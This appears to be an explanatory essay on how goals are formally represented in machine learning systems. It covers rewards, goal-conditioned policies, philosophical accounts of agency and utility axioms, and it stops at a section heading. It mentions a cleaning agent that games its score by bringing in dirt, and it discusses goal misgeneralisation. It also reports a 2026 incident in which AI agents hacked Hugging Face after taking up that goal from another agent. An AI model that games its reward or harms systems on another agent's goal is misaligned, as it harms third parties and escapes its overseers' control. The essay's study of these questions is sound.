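# Formal representations of goals in machine learning systems and their role in goal-directed behaviour

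## Goals, rewards and policies in learning systems

A machine learning system can have a goal that its designers wrote down formally, for example as a function that assigns points, a logical formula, a short program or a list of target numbers. It can also behave as if it had a goal that nobody wrote down. Both happen in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most of the vocabulary for describing machines' goals comes from this field. An old and attractive idea is that machines would become more general and more rational if their goals were explicit, general and formal.

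### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example much like this one to assess how goal-directed a system's behaviour is. A mouse starts on the middle square of a row of five, with cheese at the far left or the far right, each with probability one half. On every turn the mouse moves one square left or right, and the trial ends when it reaches either end.

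The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the mouse's square and the cheese's side. An *action* is a move. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the mouse's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *reward* is a number the mouse receives after each move, say 1 when it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. The states, the actions, the probability of each starting state, the rules for how moves change the state and the reward function together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to write down a task in reinforcement learning.

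The mouse should collect a high total, and preferably soon. The *discounted return* from time $t$ captures both wishes:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the move at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mouse that walks straight to the cheese gets 0 for its first move and 1 for its second, so its return is 0.9. A mouse that starts the wrong way and turns back needs four moves, so its return is $0.9^3$, about 0.73.

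Luck affects the return, so the usual yardstick is its average. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return from that state on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese in one of its two placements, for an average reward of 0.45. A mouse that flips a coin at every step averages slightly less, about 0.38, because it wastes steps moving back and forth.

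The reward in this example depends only on whether the mouse reaches the cheese at the present step, not on how it got there. Rewards that depend only on the present step have the *Markov property*. A reward of 1 for reaching the cheese only if the mouse never stepped away from it lacks this property, because it depends on history. The standard fix is to include in the state whether the mouse has ever stepped away, so that the reward again depends only on the present step.

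According to the reward hypothesis, rewards of this sort can stand in for goals in general, because having a goal amounts, roughly, to maximising some accumulation of reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, trace the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Mathematicians have since found limits to it.

### Habit, training and instruction

Three hypothetical mice have different policies. The habit mouse always goes left. This is a policy in the technical sense, but it doesn't depend on cheese. The reward-trained mouse began by moving at random. A learning algorithm gave it a reward of 1 for each piece of cheese and made the moves that led to cheese more likely, until the mouse followed the smell to whichever side the cheese was on. The instructed mouse was trained more broadly, on a row with cheese at one end and water at the other. Before each trial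 it received a signal, "cheese" or "water", and it learned to go to the one signalled.

When the cheese is on the left and the signal is "cheese", the habit mouse, the reward-trained mouse and the instructed mouse all walk left, and an observer could not tell them apart. If the cheese is on the right, the habit mouse still walks left and misses it. If the owner wants water instead, the reward-trained mouse keeps fetching cheese until someone retrains it with a new reward function, while the instructed mouse only needs a different signal.

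The reward-trained mouse causes the most confusion because its reward function looks like its goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the reward function. Once training stops, the experimenter can delete the function and the mouse will behave as before. Researchers disagree about whether to call what remains in the mouse a "goal". Abel and Ho describe a test from animal psychology in which experimenters move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place after minimal further training. If it does, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. The reward-trained mouse would pass a roughly similar test by smell alone, although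 it contains no separate object that stands for "cheese".

The instructed mouse does have such an object. An *explicit goal representation* is a separate thing, inside the system or given to it, that says what to achieve and that someone can change without changing the rest. Colas and colleagues define it as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

The first half, $z_g$, is a compact description of the goal, often a short list of numbers. The second half, $R_g$, is a function that measures progress towards it. For the instructed mouse, $z_g$ could be a single digit, 0 for cheese and 1 for water, and $R_g$ could return 1 when the mouse reaches that item. One reward function and one policy can serve every goal if each takes $z_g$ as an extra argument. Such a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, z_g)$, is called a *goal-conditioned policy*. Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a set of constraints on one or several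 successive states, so $z_g$ might be a target position, a picture of the desired scene, or a phrase such as "find a red object or a wooden one". In the standard set-up, engineers supply both $z_g$ and $R_g$, but Colas and colleagues focus on agents that invent their own goals and score their own progress, which they call autotelic.

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires the goal description $z_g$ to keep enough information for an optimal policy and to leave out anything irrelevant to reaching the goal. A photograph of the cheese end of the row would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it also records the lighting and the sawdust, which a policy could come to rely on.

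The reward function $R_g$ is usually used during training, while at run time the policy receives only the goal signal $z_g$. Training therefore determines how the signal "water" affects the mouse's movements, and this effect is not guaranteed to agree with $R_g$ in situations the training didn't cover.

### Specified and pursued goals

Suppose the reward function rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is on the left in every training trial. The trained mouse collects it every time, but when someone puts the cheese on the right, the mouse still walks left. The *specified goal*, which the designers stated, was cheese. The *pursued goal*, which best explains what the trained system does in both new and old situations, was the left end of the row. The two goals differed even though the reward function was correct, because walking left led to the cheese in every training trial.

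MacDermott and colleagues treat a pursued goal as the one that best explains a system's behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The hypotheses that the mouse is after the cheese and that it is after the left end predict the same moves throughout training, but opposite moves when the cheese is on the right. On this view, a pursued goal is a hypothesis about behaviour, and it can be a good one even if nothing inside the mouse corresponds to it.

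This failure is easily confused with misspecifying the goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine scoring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it removes. A clever agent will then bring in dirt each morning and clean it up. The agent pursues the specified goal perfectly, but the designers specified the wrong one. They wanted a clean floor, which is easy to state but harder to measure than the amount of dirt removed. A richer language for stating goals might therefore not have helped them, and it would not help the mouse that learned to go left.

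### From torpedoes to training signals

The idea that a machine can have a purpose is older than machine learning. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful when it may be interpreted as directed at some final condition. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Under the essay's definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement heads for no particular end state, even though someone designed it for a purpose. The essay also uses a more exact term, teleological behaviour, for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In the torpedo, the gap between its position and the target's steers its next movement so as to close the gap.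 The torpedo's goal is partly in its wiring and partly the target itself, and is not written down anywhere in the machine, so anyone who wanted the torpedo to seek something else would presumably have to rebuild it.

Early symbolic AI programs manipulated explicit symbols and represented the goal as data. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the best-known example, a program that compared the present situation with a statement of the desired one and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. This still resembles feedback, but the user could change the goal without changing the program. In classical planning, the tradition that followed, a goal is typically what Abel and Ho call a predicate on states of affairs, a condition that each state either meets or fails.

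Rao and Georgeff (1995) argued in *BDI Agents* that a goal alone is not enough for a machine in a changing world, which needs three separate components: beliefs, desires and intentions. Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. It needs beliefs because no single reading gives it the wind across the whole airspace. It needs desires, a record of its objectives and their priorities, because it is given many tasks at once (land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01, maximise runway use) and may be unable to complete them all. With only these two components, it could use classical decision theory to recompute the best action whenever anything changed, but the wind can also shift during the computation, and recalculating takes time needed for landing aircraft. The system therefore also keeps intentions, which are courses of action it has chosen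 and does not reconsider at every step. Its designers decide how firmly it holds to them. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, while an open-minded agent lets either kind of change override them.

Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's original account of desires and intentions and observe that influential implementations had reduced goals to passing events. An event triggered a suitable plan, but the goal itself was not explicitly represented. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) argue for representing goals explicitly. They grant that an agent could consist only of plans that its programmers wrote to achieve its goals. But such an agent has no record of what each plan is for, which becomes a problem when a plan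 fails for unforeseen reasons. Explicit representation also lets an agent adopt new goals when its owner or another agent asks.

In deep learning, by contrast, the neural networks that learned to play video games at a superhuman level received their goal as a score during training, which the learning algorithm used to adjust the network's parameters. The finished network usually had no designated place where the goal was stored. Some researchers drew a bold conclusion from such successes. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, opens with the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues (2021) that reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows knowledge, perception, language and generalisation. Within deep learning, goal-conditioned policies still take a goal as input. Language model agents also do so in a looser sense, as they are large language models that act in repeated steps,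 usually on a goal written in ordinary text.

### The thesis and its three claims

The thesis is that explicit, general, formal goals would make AI systems more general and more rationally goal-directed. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests something similar from cognitive science, that a plausible account of goal-directed learning may have to extend reward-based frameworks to address goals formally. As stated, the thesis conflates three claims that need quite different evidence.

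The *expressibility claim* is that one formal goal language can express the goals people care about. A goal language is a set of goal expressions, with rules for combining them and a rule that gives each one a meaning. Its *expressivity* is the range of preferences over behaviour that it can express. Mathematicians can prove or refute much of this claim without building a system. Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages, from Markov reward to temporal logic and reward-producing programs. The languages differ in what they can express and in how easily a machine can compute with them.

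According to the *generality claim*, giving a system explicit formal goals lets it handle more kinds of task, including new ones. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' argument about taking on requests is an early form of this claim. However, a system can accept a goal without being able to achieve it. Someone could add a code for "stay near the middle" to the instructed mouse's signal, but only experiments could show whether the mouse then stayed there, because that would depend on what its policy had learned.

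The *rationality claim* is that explicit formal goals make a system's behaviour more consistently directed at those goals. This consistency is separate from generality, since the torpedo pursues its one target very consistently and is useless for anything else. It is also separate from success, because Russell and Norvig tie rationality to expected success given what the agent has perceived. A pedestrian who crosses a clear street has acted rationally even if a door falls off a passing airliner and hits him. A success rate is therefore weak evidence for the rationality claim unless one also knows what information the system had.

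Abel and Ho give an example that bears on both generality and rationality. A rat has learned the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one on one side, and the best route by way of a small pink one on the other. Now it should collect all three. Averaging the two routes could send it straight down the middle, past both small cheeses, whereas combining the two goals and then working out a new route gets all three. The example implies that a system should store and combine goals rather than finished behaviours. That seems correct, and it is probably the best short argument for the thesis. However, it assumes that the rat can act well on any combined goal it receives, which is uncertain when the policy is learned.

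## What it takes for a learning system to have a goal

The thesis that explicit goals would improve AI systems depends on being able to tell whether a system has a goal. Researchers have based the answer on how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal, on its internal states, on its training history, or on where its goals came from. A thermostat has a goal on some of these accounts but not others, and the accounts also differ on whether a system must represent its goal explicitly.

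### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Dennett observed that one can predict what a thing will do by calculating from its physics, by assuming that it works as its designers intended, or by treating it as a rational agent. He called the last of these the *intentional stance*. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have in its position, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. On the interpretive account that follows from this, a system has a goal if ascribing the goal to it helps predict what it does.

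The reward hypothesis goes back to Sutton, who reached a similar view by a different route. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that the field had neglected its real objective of handing responsibility for decisions to the AI system itself. A week later he wrote a note on what makes something purposeful, and took his answer from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rises through water until an inverted jar traps it. A frog may get stuck under the same jar, but it keeps the same end and tries different means until it finds a way round.

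Sutton's 2016 note *The Definition of Intelligence* starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton argued that whether a system has a goal depends on who is observing it. It has a goal for an observer who finds it more useful to think about the system's outcomes than its mechanisms. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant for a home-owner, who needs to know only what it does, but not for the engineer who repairs it and needs to know how it works. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that the computer is trying to checkmate him, while the programmer, who knows how shallow its search is, can predict it from its workings and beat it. According to a summary by mkschleg, Sutton's 2020 journal article *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* presents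 the same view.

An awkward consequence of Sutton's definition is that a system can lose its goal when somebody learns more about it. Talking about a large neural network's goals is useful partly because nobody can predict the network by reading its parameters, so better tools for reading networks could make the goals disappear. Dennett resisted this, arguing that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss a real pattern. A customer who wants to buy shares might phone a broker or write a letter. The Martians would have to calculate each case separately, and would not see that the two have anything in common.

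Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies the intentional stance to current AI agents. Levine agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals and that the goals belong to their human operators, but points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also thinks agency comes in degrees, and that a chess engine planning many moves ahead to reach checkmate has more of it than a thermostat pursuing a temperature. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness quantifies these degrees.

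The interpretive account doesn't require an explicit goal representation or any other particular structure inside the system, but it does require that attributing a goal improve predictions of the system's behaviour. "It always moves left" predicts the habit mouse's behaviour exactly as well as "it wants to reach the left end", so attributing the goal doesn't improve the prediction. If someone puts a barrier in the row and the mouse climbs over it, attributing the goal starts to help.

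### Goals as internal states

Abel and Ho describe goals as internal representations with two properties. First, goals control rational behaviour: someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will train for it and turn up at the starting line. This distinguishes goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. Second, goals are compositional, meaning they combine systematically with one another and with knowledge. A runner who adds the goal of avoiding injury will still practise, but will lengthen the runs gradually, and will start to stretch on learning that stretching prevents injuries. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, but the properties suggest a workable criterion: a system has a goal if an internal state that stands for some outcome combines with what the system knows to control its actions.

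Psychologists test animals for such a state by *outcome devaluation*, which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made central to the study of goal-directed action. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by following them with an injection that makes it ill. Finally, they put back the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and count the rat's presses. They compare this count with that of a rat that still finds the pellets appealing.

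If the devalued rat presses less, it has combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. If it presses just as much, the lever itself seems to trigger the response, which psychologists call a habit. Long training often turns a goal-directed action into a habit. Dickinson and Balleine also wanted evidence that the animal is sensitive to cause and effect. If pellets begin to arrive just as often without pressing, a rat that presses to get pellets should slow down.

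The test works only if the pellets are withheld at the end. Otherwise, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something nasty. Withholding them also avoids a problem with the simpler test of moving the reward, which the reward-trained mouse could pass by following the smell of cheese. The rat can't tell from the smell of an empty dispenser that pellets have lost their value.

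Of the four accounts, this one comes closest to requiring an explicit goal representation. A rat that passes the test must store the value of the outcome separately enough from the routine for getting it that one can change without the other. This behavioural evidence shows that the two are separable but not what form the goal takes, and a rat presumably doesn't use a formula. Researchers can also examine the internals of artificial networks by probing.

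Representing goals may not be enough either. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that systems become more agentive as they acquire better mechanisms for keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, a requirement he thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked. He had made a related case in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025), against the common assumption in AI that agency is simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. A system that represents twenty goals and abandons each one halfway still meets the basic criterion for every one of them. This matters for the rationality claim because adding explicit goals to a system and making it pursue them consistently are separate engineering tasks.

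### Goals from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) tried to explain why machine learning researchers call reinforcement learning systems "agents" but don't call image classifiers or spam filters that. He began with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action if learning has connected it to an internal state partly because that state indicates something about the environment. For example, a bird's visual system responds to red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when this happens because the pellets are tasty, so its pecking counts as an action.

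Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also fits this description. Training on labelled images adjusted its connections to make the correct labels more probable. Some internal pattern came to cause the label "panda" because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

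AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the system's outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward and the next state, which depends partly on the system's action. To do well, the system has to learn actions that bring no reward now but make reward available later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and bases his criterion for agency on it. Under this criterion, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning, and that process uses information about which inputs follow which outputs to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

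*Q-learning*, one of his main examples, shows how a training algorithm can have this sensitivity. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the *temporal difference error*:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose an artificial rat starts with every estimate at 0, uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and corrects each estimate by the full error. On the first trial it presses the lever and a pellet appears, but there is no reward yet, so the error is 0. It then eats the pellet and receives a reward of 1, which raises its estimate for eating to 1. On the second trial, pressing still brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a state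 where the best action, eating, now has an estimate of 1. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, so the estimate for pressing rises to 0.9, reflecting the reward from the food that follows.

The artificial rat would fail the devaluation test. If the experimenters spoil the pellets while the lever is away, its estimate for eating drops, but its estimate for pressing stays at 0.9, because the algorithm corrects that number only when the rat presses. When the lever returns, the rat presses it right away. R-Max, another algorithm that Butlin discusses, keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state, and searches through both before it acts. Once the second table records that the pellets are bad, the search no longer selects pressing.

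Butlin counts both as agents because both came to select actions for the sake of later reward. He says his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, so the disagreement with the psychologists is partly about what "goal" means. A Q-learner has a goal in the sense that its behaviour is for something, but not in the sense that a current valuation of the outcome guides what it does.

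Butlin's account is harder to accept when applied to copies. If engineers recorded what a reinforcement learning system does in every state and used supervised learning to train a second network to do the same, he would count the original as an agent but not the copy, because the copy's own learning process was insensitive to instrumental value. On his account, a reinforcement learning system also remains an agent after engineers freeze its parameters and it can no longer learn. He likewise accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that philosophers imagine emerging from a swamp by chance, would not immediately be an agent. In defence, he argues that an account based only on what happens at the moment of choice has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a deep network that learned Atari games by Q-learning, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

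This history doesn't help anyone predict what the copy will do, but it does supply a standard of success. On Butlin's account, the mouse that kept walking left after the cheese had moved is failing at its goal, because training selected its movements for their contribution to reward, and reward came from cheese. On the interpretive account, the mouse is succeeding at a different goal. Engineers need both descriptions, which is one reason to distinguish the specified goal from the pursued goal.

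Butlin's criterion doesn't require an explicit goal inside the system. His clearest example is *Monte Carlo control*, in which the system follows a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action in each state, then switches to the actions with the higher averages. The system never represents which states its actions lead to, but it still counts as an agent under the criterion. Its reward function can stay outside it, as it did for the reward-trained mouse.

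### Whose goal it is

None of these accounts depends on who chose the goal, but Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, thinks this makes a fundamental difference. He grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that for now these are imposed from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. On this origin account, a system has a goal in the full sense only if the goal arises from the system itself. Shea applies the distinction even to AI systems that start to pursue non-aligned goals, so a goal that nobody wanted is not automatically the system's own. He thinks AI systems could in principle develop their own purposes without being biological, and he sees tiny hints of this already, but developers could also choose to keep them as tools.

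In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane denies that AI agents have goals. A thermostat regulates temperature without having that as a goal, and he thinks the same holds for any program whose goals depend on a human. AI agents do develop unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane considers these meaningless apart from the human aims they serve, just as running past a defender is meaningless apart from trying to score. In his view, living things can generate goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep them alive.

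The argument from sub-goals seems too strong. An employee's assignment may make sense only within the employer's plans, yet the employee surely has the goal of finishing it. Cochrane could reply that the employee also cares about something, such as getting paid, and that the AI agent doesn't. But then the argument would depend mainly on caring, and the dependence of sub-goals on larger goals would add very little to it.

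In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish *agentic* systems, whose competence lies in workflows that engineers built around them, from *agentive* systems, whose capabilities arise within. They argue that genuine agency requires a system to internalise its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. To meet this requirement, they propose the Goal-Identity-Configurator architecture, which breaks large goals into smaller ones and maintains an identity that changes over time. It tries out actions in a separately trained world model before taking them, and a learned component, the configurator, regulates the rest. The system also directs its own learning. According to the paper, as quoted by Downes (2026), the agent would update its parameters from what happens in deployment and also train on hypothetical sequences of events that it generates with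 its world model.

This architecture requires an internal goal structure, but it may not satisfy Cochrane, because breaking a goal into parts yields sub-goals, and his objection applies to sub-goals that the system derives itself. In *Telogenesis*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the narrower problem of whether an agent's priorities for attention can emerge from its own cognitive state, since goal-conditioned systems normally receive their goals from outside. Colas and colleagues' autotelic agents already invent their own goals. In all such designs, however, engineers choose the procedure that generates the goals. Evolution arguably played much the same role in producing hunger, so a defender of the origin account must explain why an animal shaped by evolution has purposes of its own while a system designed by an engineer does not. Cochrane explains the difference by appealing to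 self-maintenance.

Engineers mostly define agency the other way round. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as something that decides what to do in pursuit of goals it has been given, and a goal specification is one component of the definition. A robot on a predefined trajectory doesn't qualify because someone fixed its course of action in advance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes setting goals from achieving them. An *entity* sets goals, which are desired states of the world, and uses a *system* to achieve them, though the entity and system may overlap to any degree.

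An explicit goal is not sufficient on the origin account, because an engineer who types a formula into a machine is clearly imposing a purpose on it. But this doesn't count against the generality or rationality claims, since a system can pursue an imposed goal flexibly and consistently.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the accounts to five systems. The entries for the chess engine and the two language model agents depend on how engineers built and trained those systems.

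| System | Interpretive: does a goal help to predict it? | Representational: does an inner goal state combine with knowledge? | Training-history: did it learn to act for later reward? | Origin: is the goal its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes for its owner, no for its repairer | No; it has a setting but no knowledge to combine with it | No; it learned nothing | No |
| Chess engine | Yes for most opponents | Yes in a narrow sense, if it searches for moves that lead to a win | Yes if it learned by self-play, no if programmers supplied everything | No |
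| Pure next-token predictor | Weakly; "it continues the text plausibly" | Not on the evidence of its training alone | No | No |
| Language model agent with a prompted goal | Yes | Probably; it uses what it knows to serve the prompt | Yes if its training rewarded whole sequences of actions | No |
| Agent that took its goal from another agent | Yes | Probably, for the same reason | Depends on its training, not on who set the goal | No, although no human set it |
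| *Must the goal be explicit?* | *No* | *It must be a distinct inner state, though not a formal one* | *No* | *Not for Shea or Cochrane; Xing and colleagues require an internal goal structure* |

On the training-history account, whether a chess engine counts as an agent depends on engineering details that an opponent might not notice. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched ahead and scored positions with a function that people had tuned. That makes it close to what Butlin calls a planner, a system that works out a policy from a model its programmer supplied. Butlin doesn't count planners as agents, because they don't learn. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it counts as an agent.

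A next-token predictor is a language model trained only to guess the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Richard Sutton said in 2025 that large language models have no goals. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* that their goal was next-token prediction, Sutton answered that this was "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model in ordinary use has no way to discover that it was wrong. In his view, these models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world.

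This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 note. If a system has a goal only relative to an observer, then the claim that "language models don't have goals" is incomplete unless it specifies the observer. Most users cannot predict what a language model will do from its mechanism, but they can predict it quite well by asking what it is trying to produce.

Sutton's two positions are easier to reconcile if they address different questions, with the 2016 note asking when an observer should ascribe a goal to a system and the 2025 remarks asking what a system can learn from. In an interview with AIhub, he said that a system must have a goal and that the modern way to formulate one is reward, which is a claim about the signal that training supplies. He had argued as early as 2001 that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself, and reward gives it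 a way to check. On this reading, his complaint in 2025 was that training on prediction specifies no goal concerning the world, but a system trained this way could still pursue a goal in the sense of his 2016 note.

Patel replied that some models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning on top of prediction training, and that these do seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that mathematical systems can have the goal of finding a proof, which people in some way give them, but said that mathematics resembles planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Patel also described a model that tries one approach to a problem, identifies it as wrong and starts again with another. Sutton answered that the model isn't surprised in any sense that would change it. Yet the model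 keeps its end fixed and varies its means, which Sutton had once followed James in treating as the mark of purpose, and the frog would still have had a purpose even if it had forgotten the jar the next day.

Butlin agrees with Sutton about the pure predictor for much the same reason. During prediction training, the model's outputs never affect its later inputs, so it cannot learn to exploit such effects. He adds that a language system could learn to produce one output for the sake of later ones if its training let outputs affect inputs and included a way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks meets both conditions. Sutton's claim therefore seems right about pure prediction, but it does not extend to models that have since learned from the results of their own actions.

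For such an agent, the prompt works much like the signal "water" does for the instructed mouse. Someone can replace "book a flight to Rome" with "book a flight to Oslo" and change nothing else. A user can also run a rough version of the devaluation test by mentioning, halfway through the task, that the meeting in Rome is cancelled, without telling the agent to stop. If the agent then abandons the booking, it has combined new knowledge with its goal. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* excludes a language model without memory because it doesn't pursue goals across interactions, but a developer can add memory. The prompted goal is harder to fit into Butlin's account, which connects goals to the feedback that shaped the system. Training presumably rewarded completing users' tasks in general, so booking the flight to Rome is either a means to that or an instance of it,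 and Butlin's criterion doesn't determine which.

The last case in the table comes from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Levine, the agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and no human had supplied it. The assumption that every goal comes from a human operator therefore fails, at least for this goal. Cochrane, writing in Information Age, treats the incident as an example of unexpected sub-goals, which he would trace back to the task people originally set. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the agent that passed on the goal was acting as an entity as well as a system. Shea would presumably still count the goal as an imposed purpose, even though a machine imposed it.

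Someone defending the site would have cared less about all of this than about what the agents were trying to achieve. Investigators could find that out because the agents had reasoned in readable text about how to carry out the hack.

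## Goals as rewards, utilities and models of a desired world

Most formal accounts of goals start from preferences. A designer judges which of any two outcomes is better, and a mathematician looks for numbers that reproduce those judgements. Mathematicians now know which preferences can be represented this way, and some quite ordinary ones can't. If all of them could, we could state every goal in one formal language, and the expressibility claim would be true.

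### From preferences to utility

The classical result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $A \succsim B$ when someone likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ when they like the two equally. The theorem needs four axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both).
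- *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence.* $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any lottery $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some probability $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

Independence is the hardest axiom to interpret. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two coins that have the same bias. One yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias, because both coins yield chocolate on tails.

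Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome $o$ a number, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_o A(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o B(o)\,u(o)$$

where $A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ in lottery $A$. In other words, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility.

Continuity also gives us a way to find the numbers. Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to water and water to nothing. We assign cheese a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. We then offer the mouse a choice between water for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, and adjust $p$ until the mouse doesn't care which it gets. If that happens at $p = 0.6$, water has a utility of 0.6.

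The utilities of 1 for cheese and 0 for nothing were arbitrary. If they were 15 and 5 instead, water's utility would be $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 5 = 11$, and the mouse would make the same choices. In general, $au + b$ represents the same preferences as $u$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Water is 60% of the way from nothing to cheese on every such scale. The preferences determine only that ratio, so a utility of 11 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho conclude that utilities and rewards are part of a goal's syntax, and that its meaning is the preference ordering they represent.

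Each axiom also rules out some goals. Completeness, for example, rules out the goals of a person who cannot rank justice against mercy but is not indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore objects that anyone who accepts reward as the general form of a goal must give up incomparable values.

Transitivity can fail when a goal comes from several people. Developers often train a reward function on people's comparisons between a model's answers. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. The differences between scores around the cycle must add up to zero, but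 the preferences require them all to be positive. A better network wouldn't help, because this is true even when the network's internal representation keeps every distinction between the answers.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published his paradox, a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires the same answer to both. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality in general that stating a goal is separate from pursuing it rationally. That reply works for people who choose by mistake, but is less convincing for someone who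 has seen the arithmetic and still values the certainty.

### The reward hypothesis

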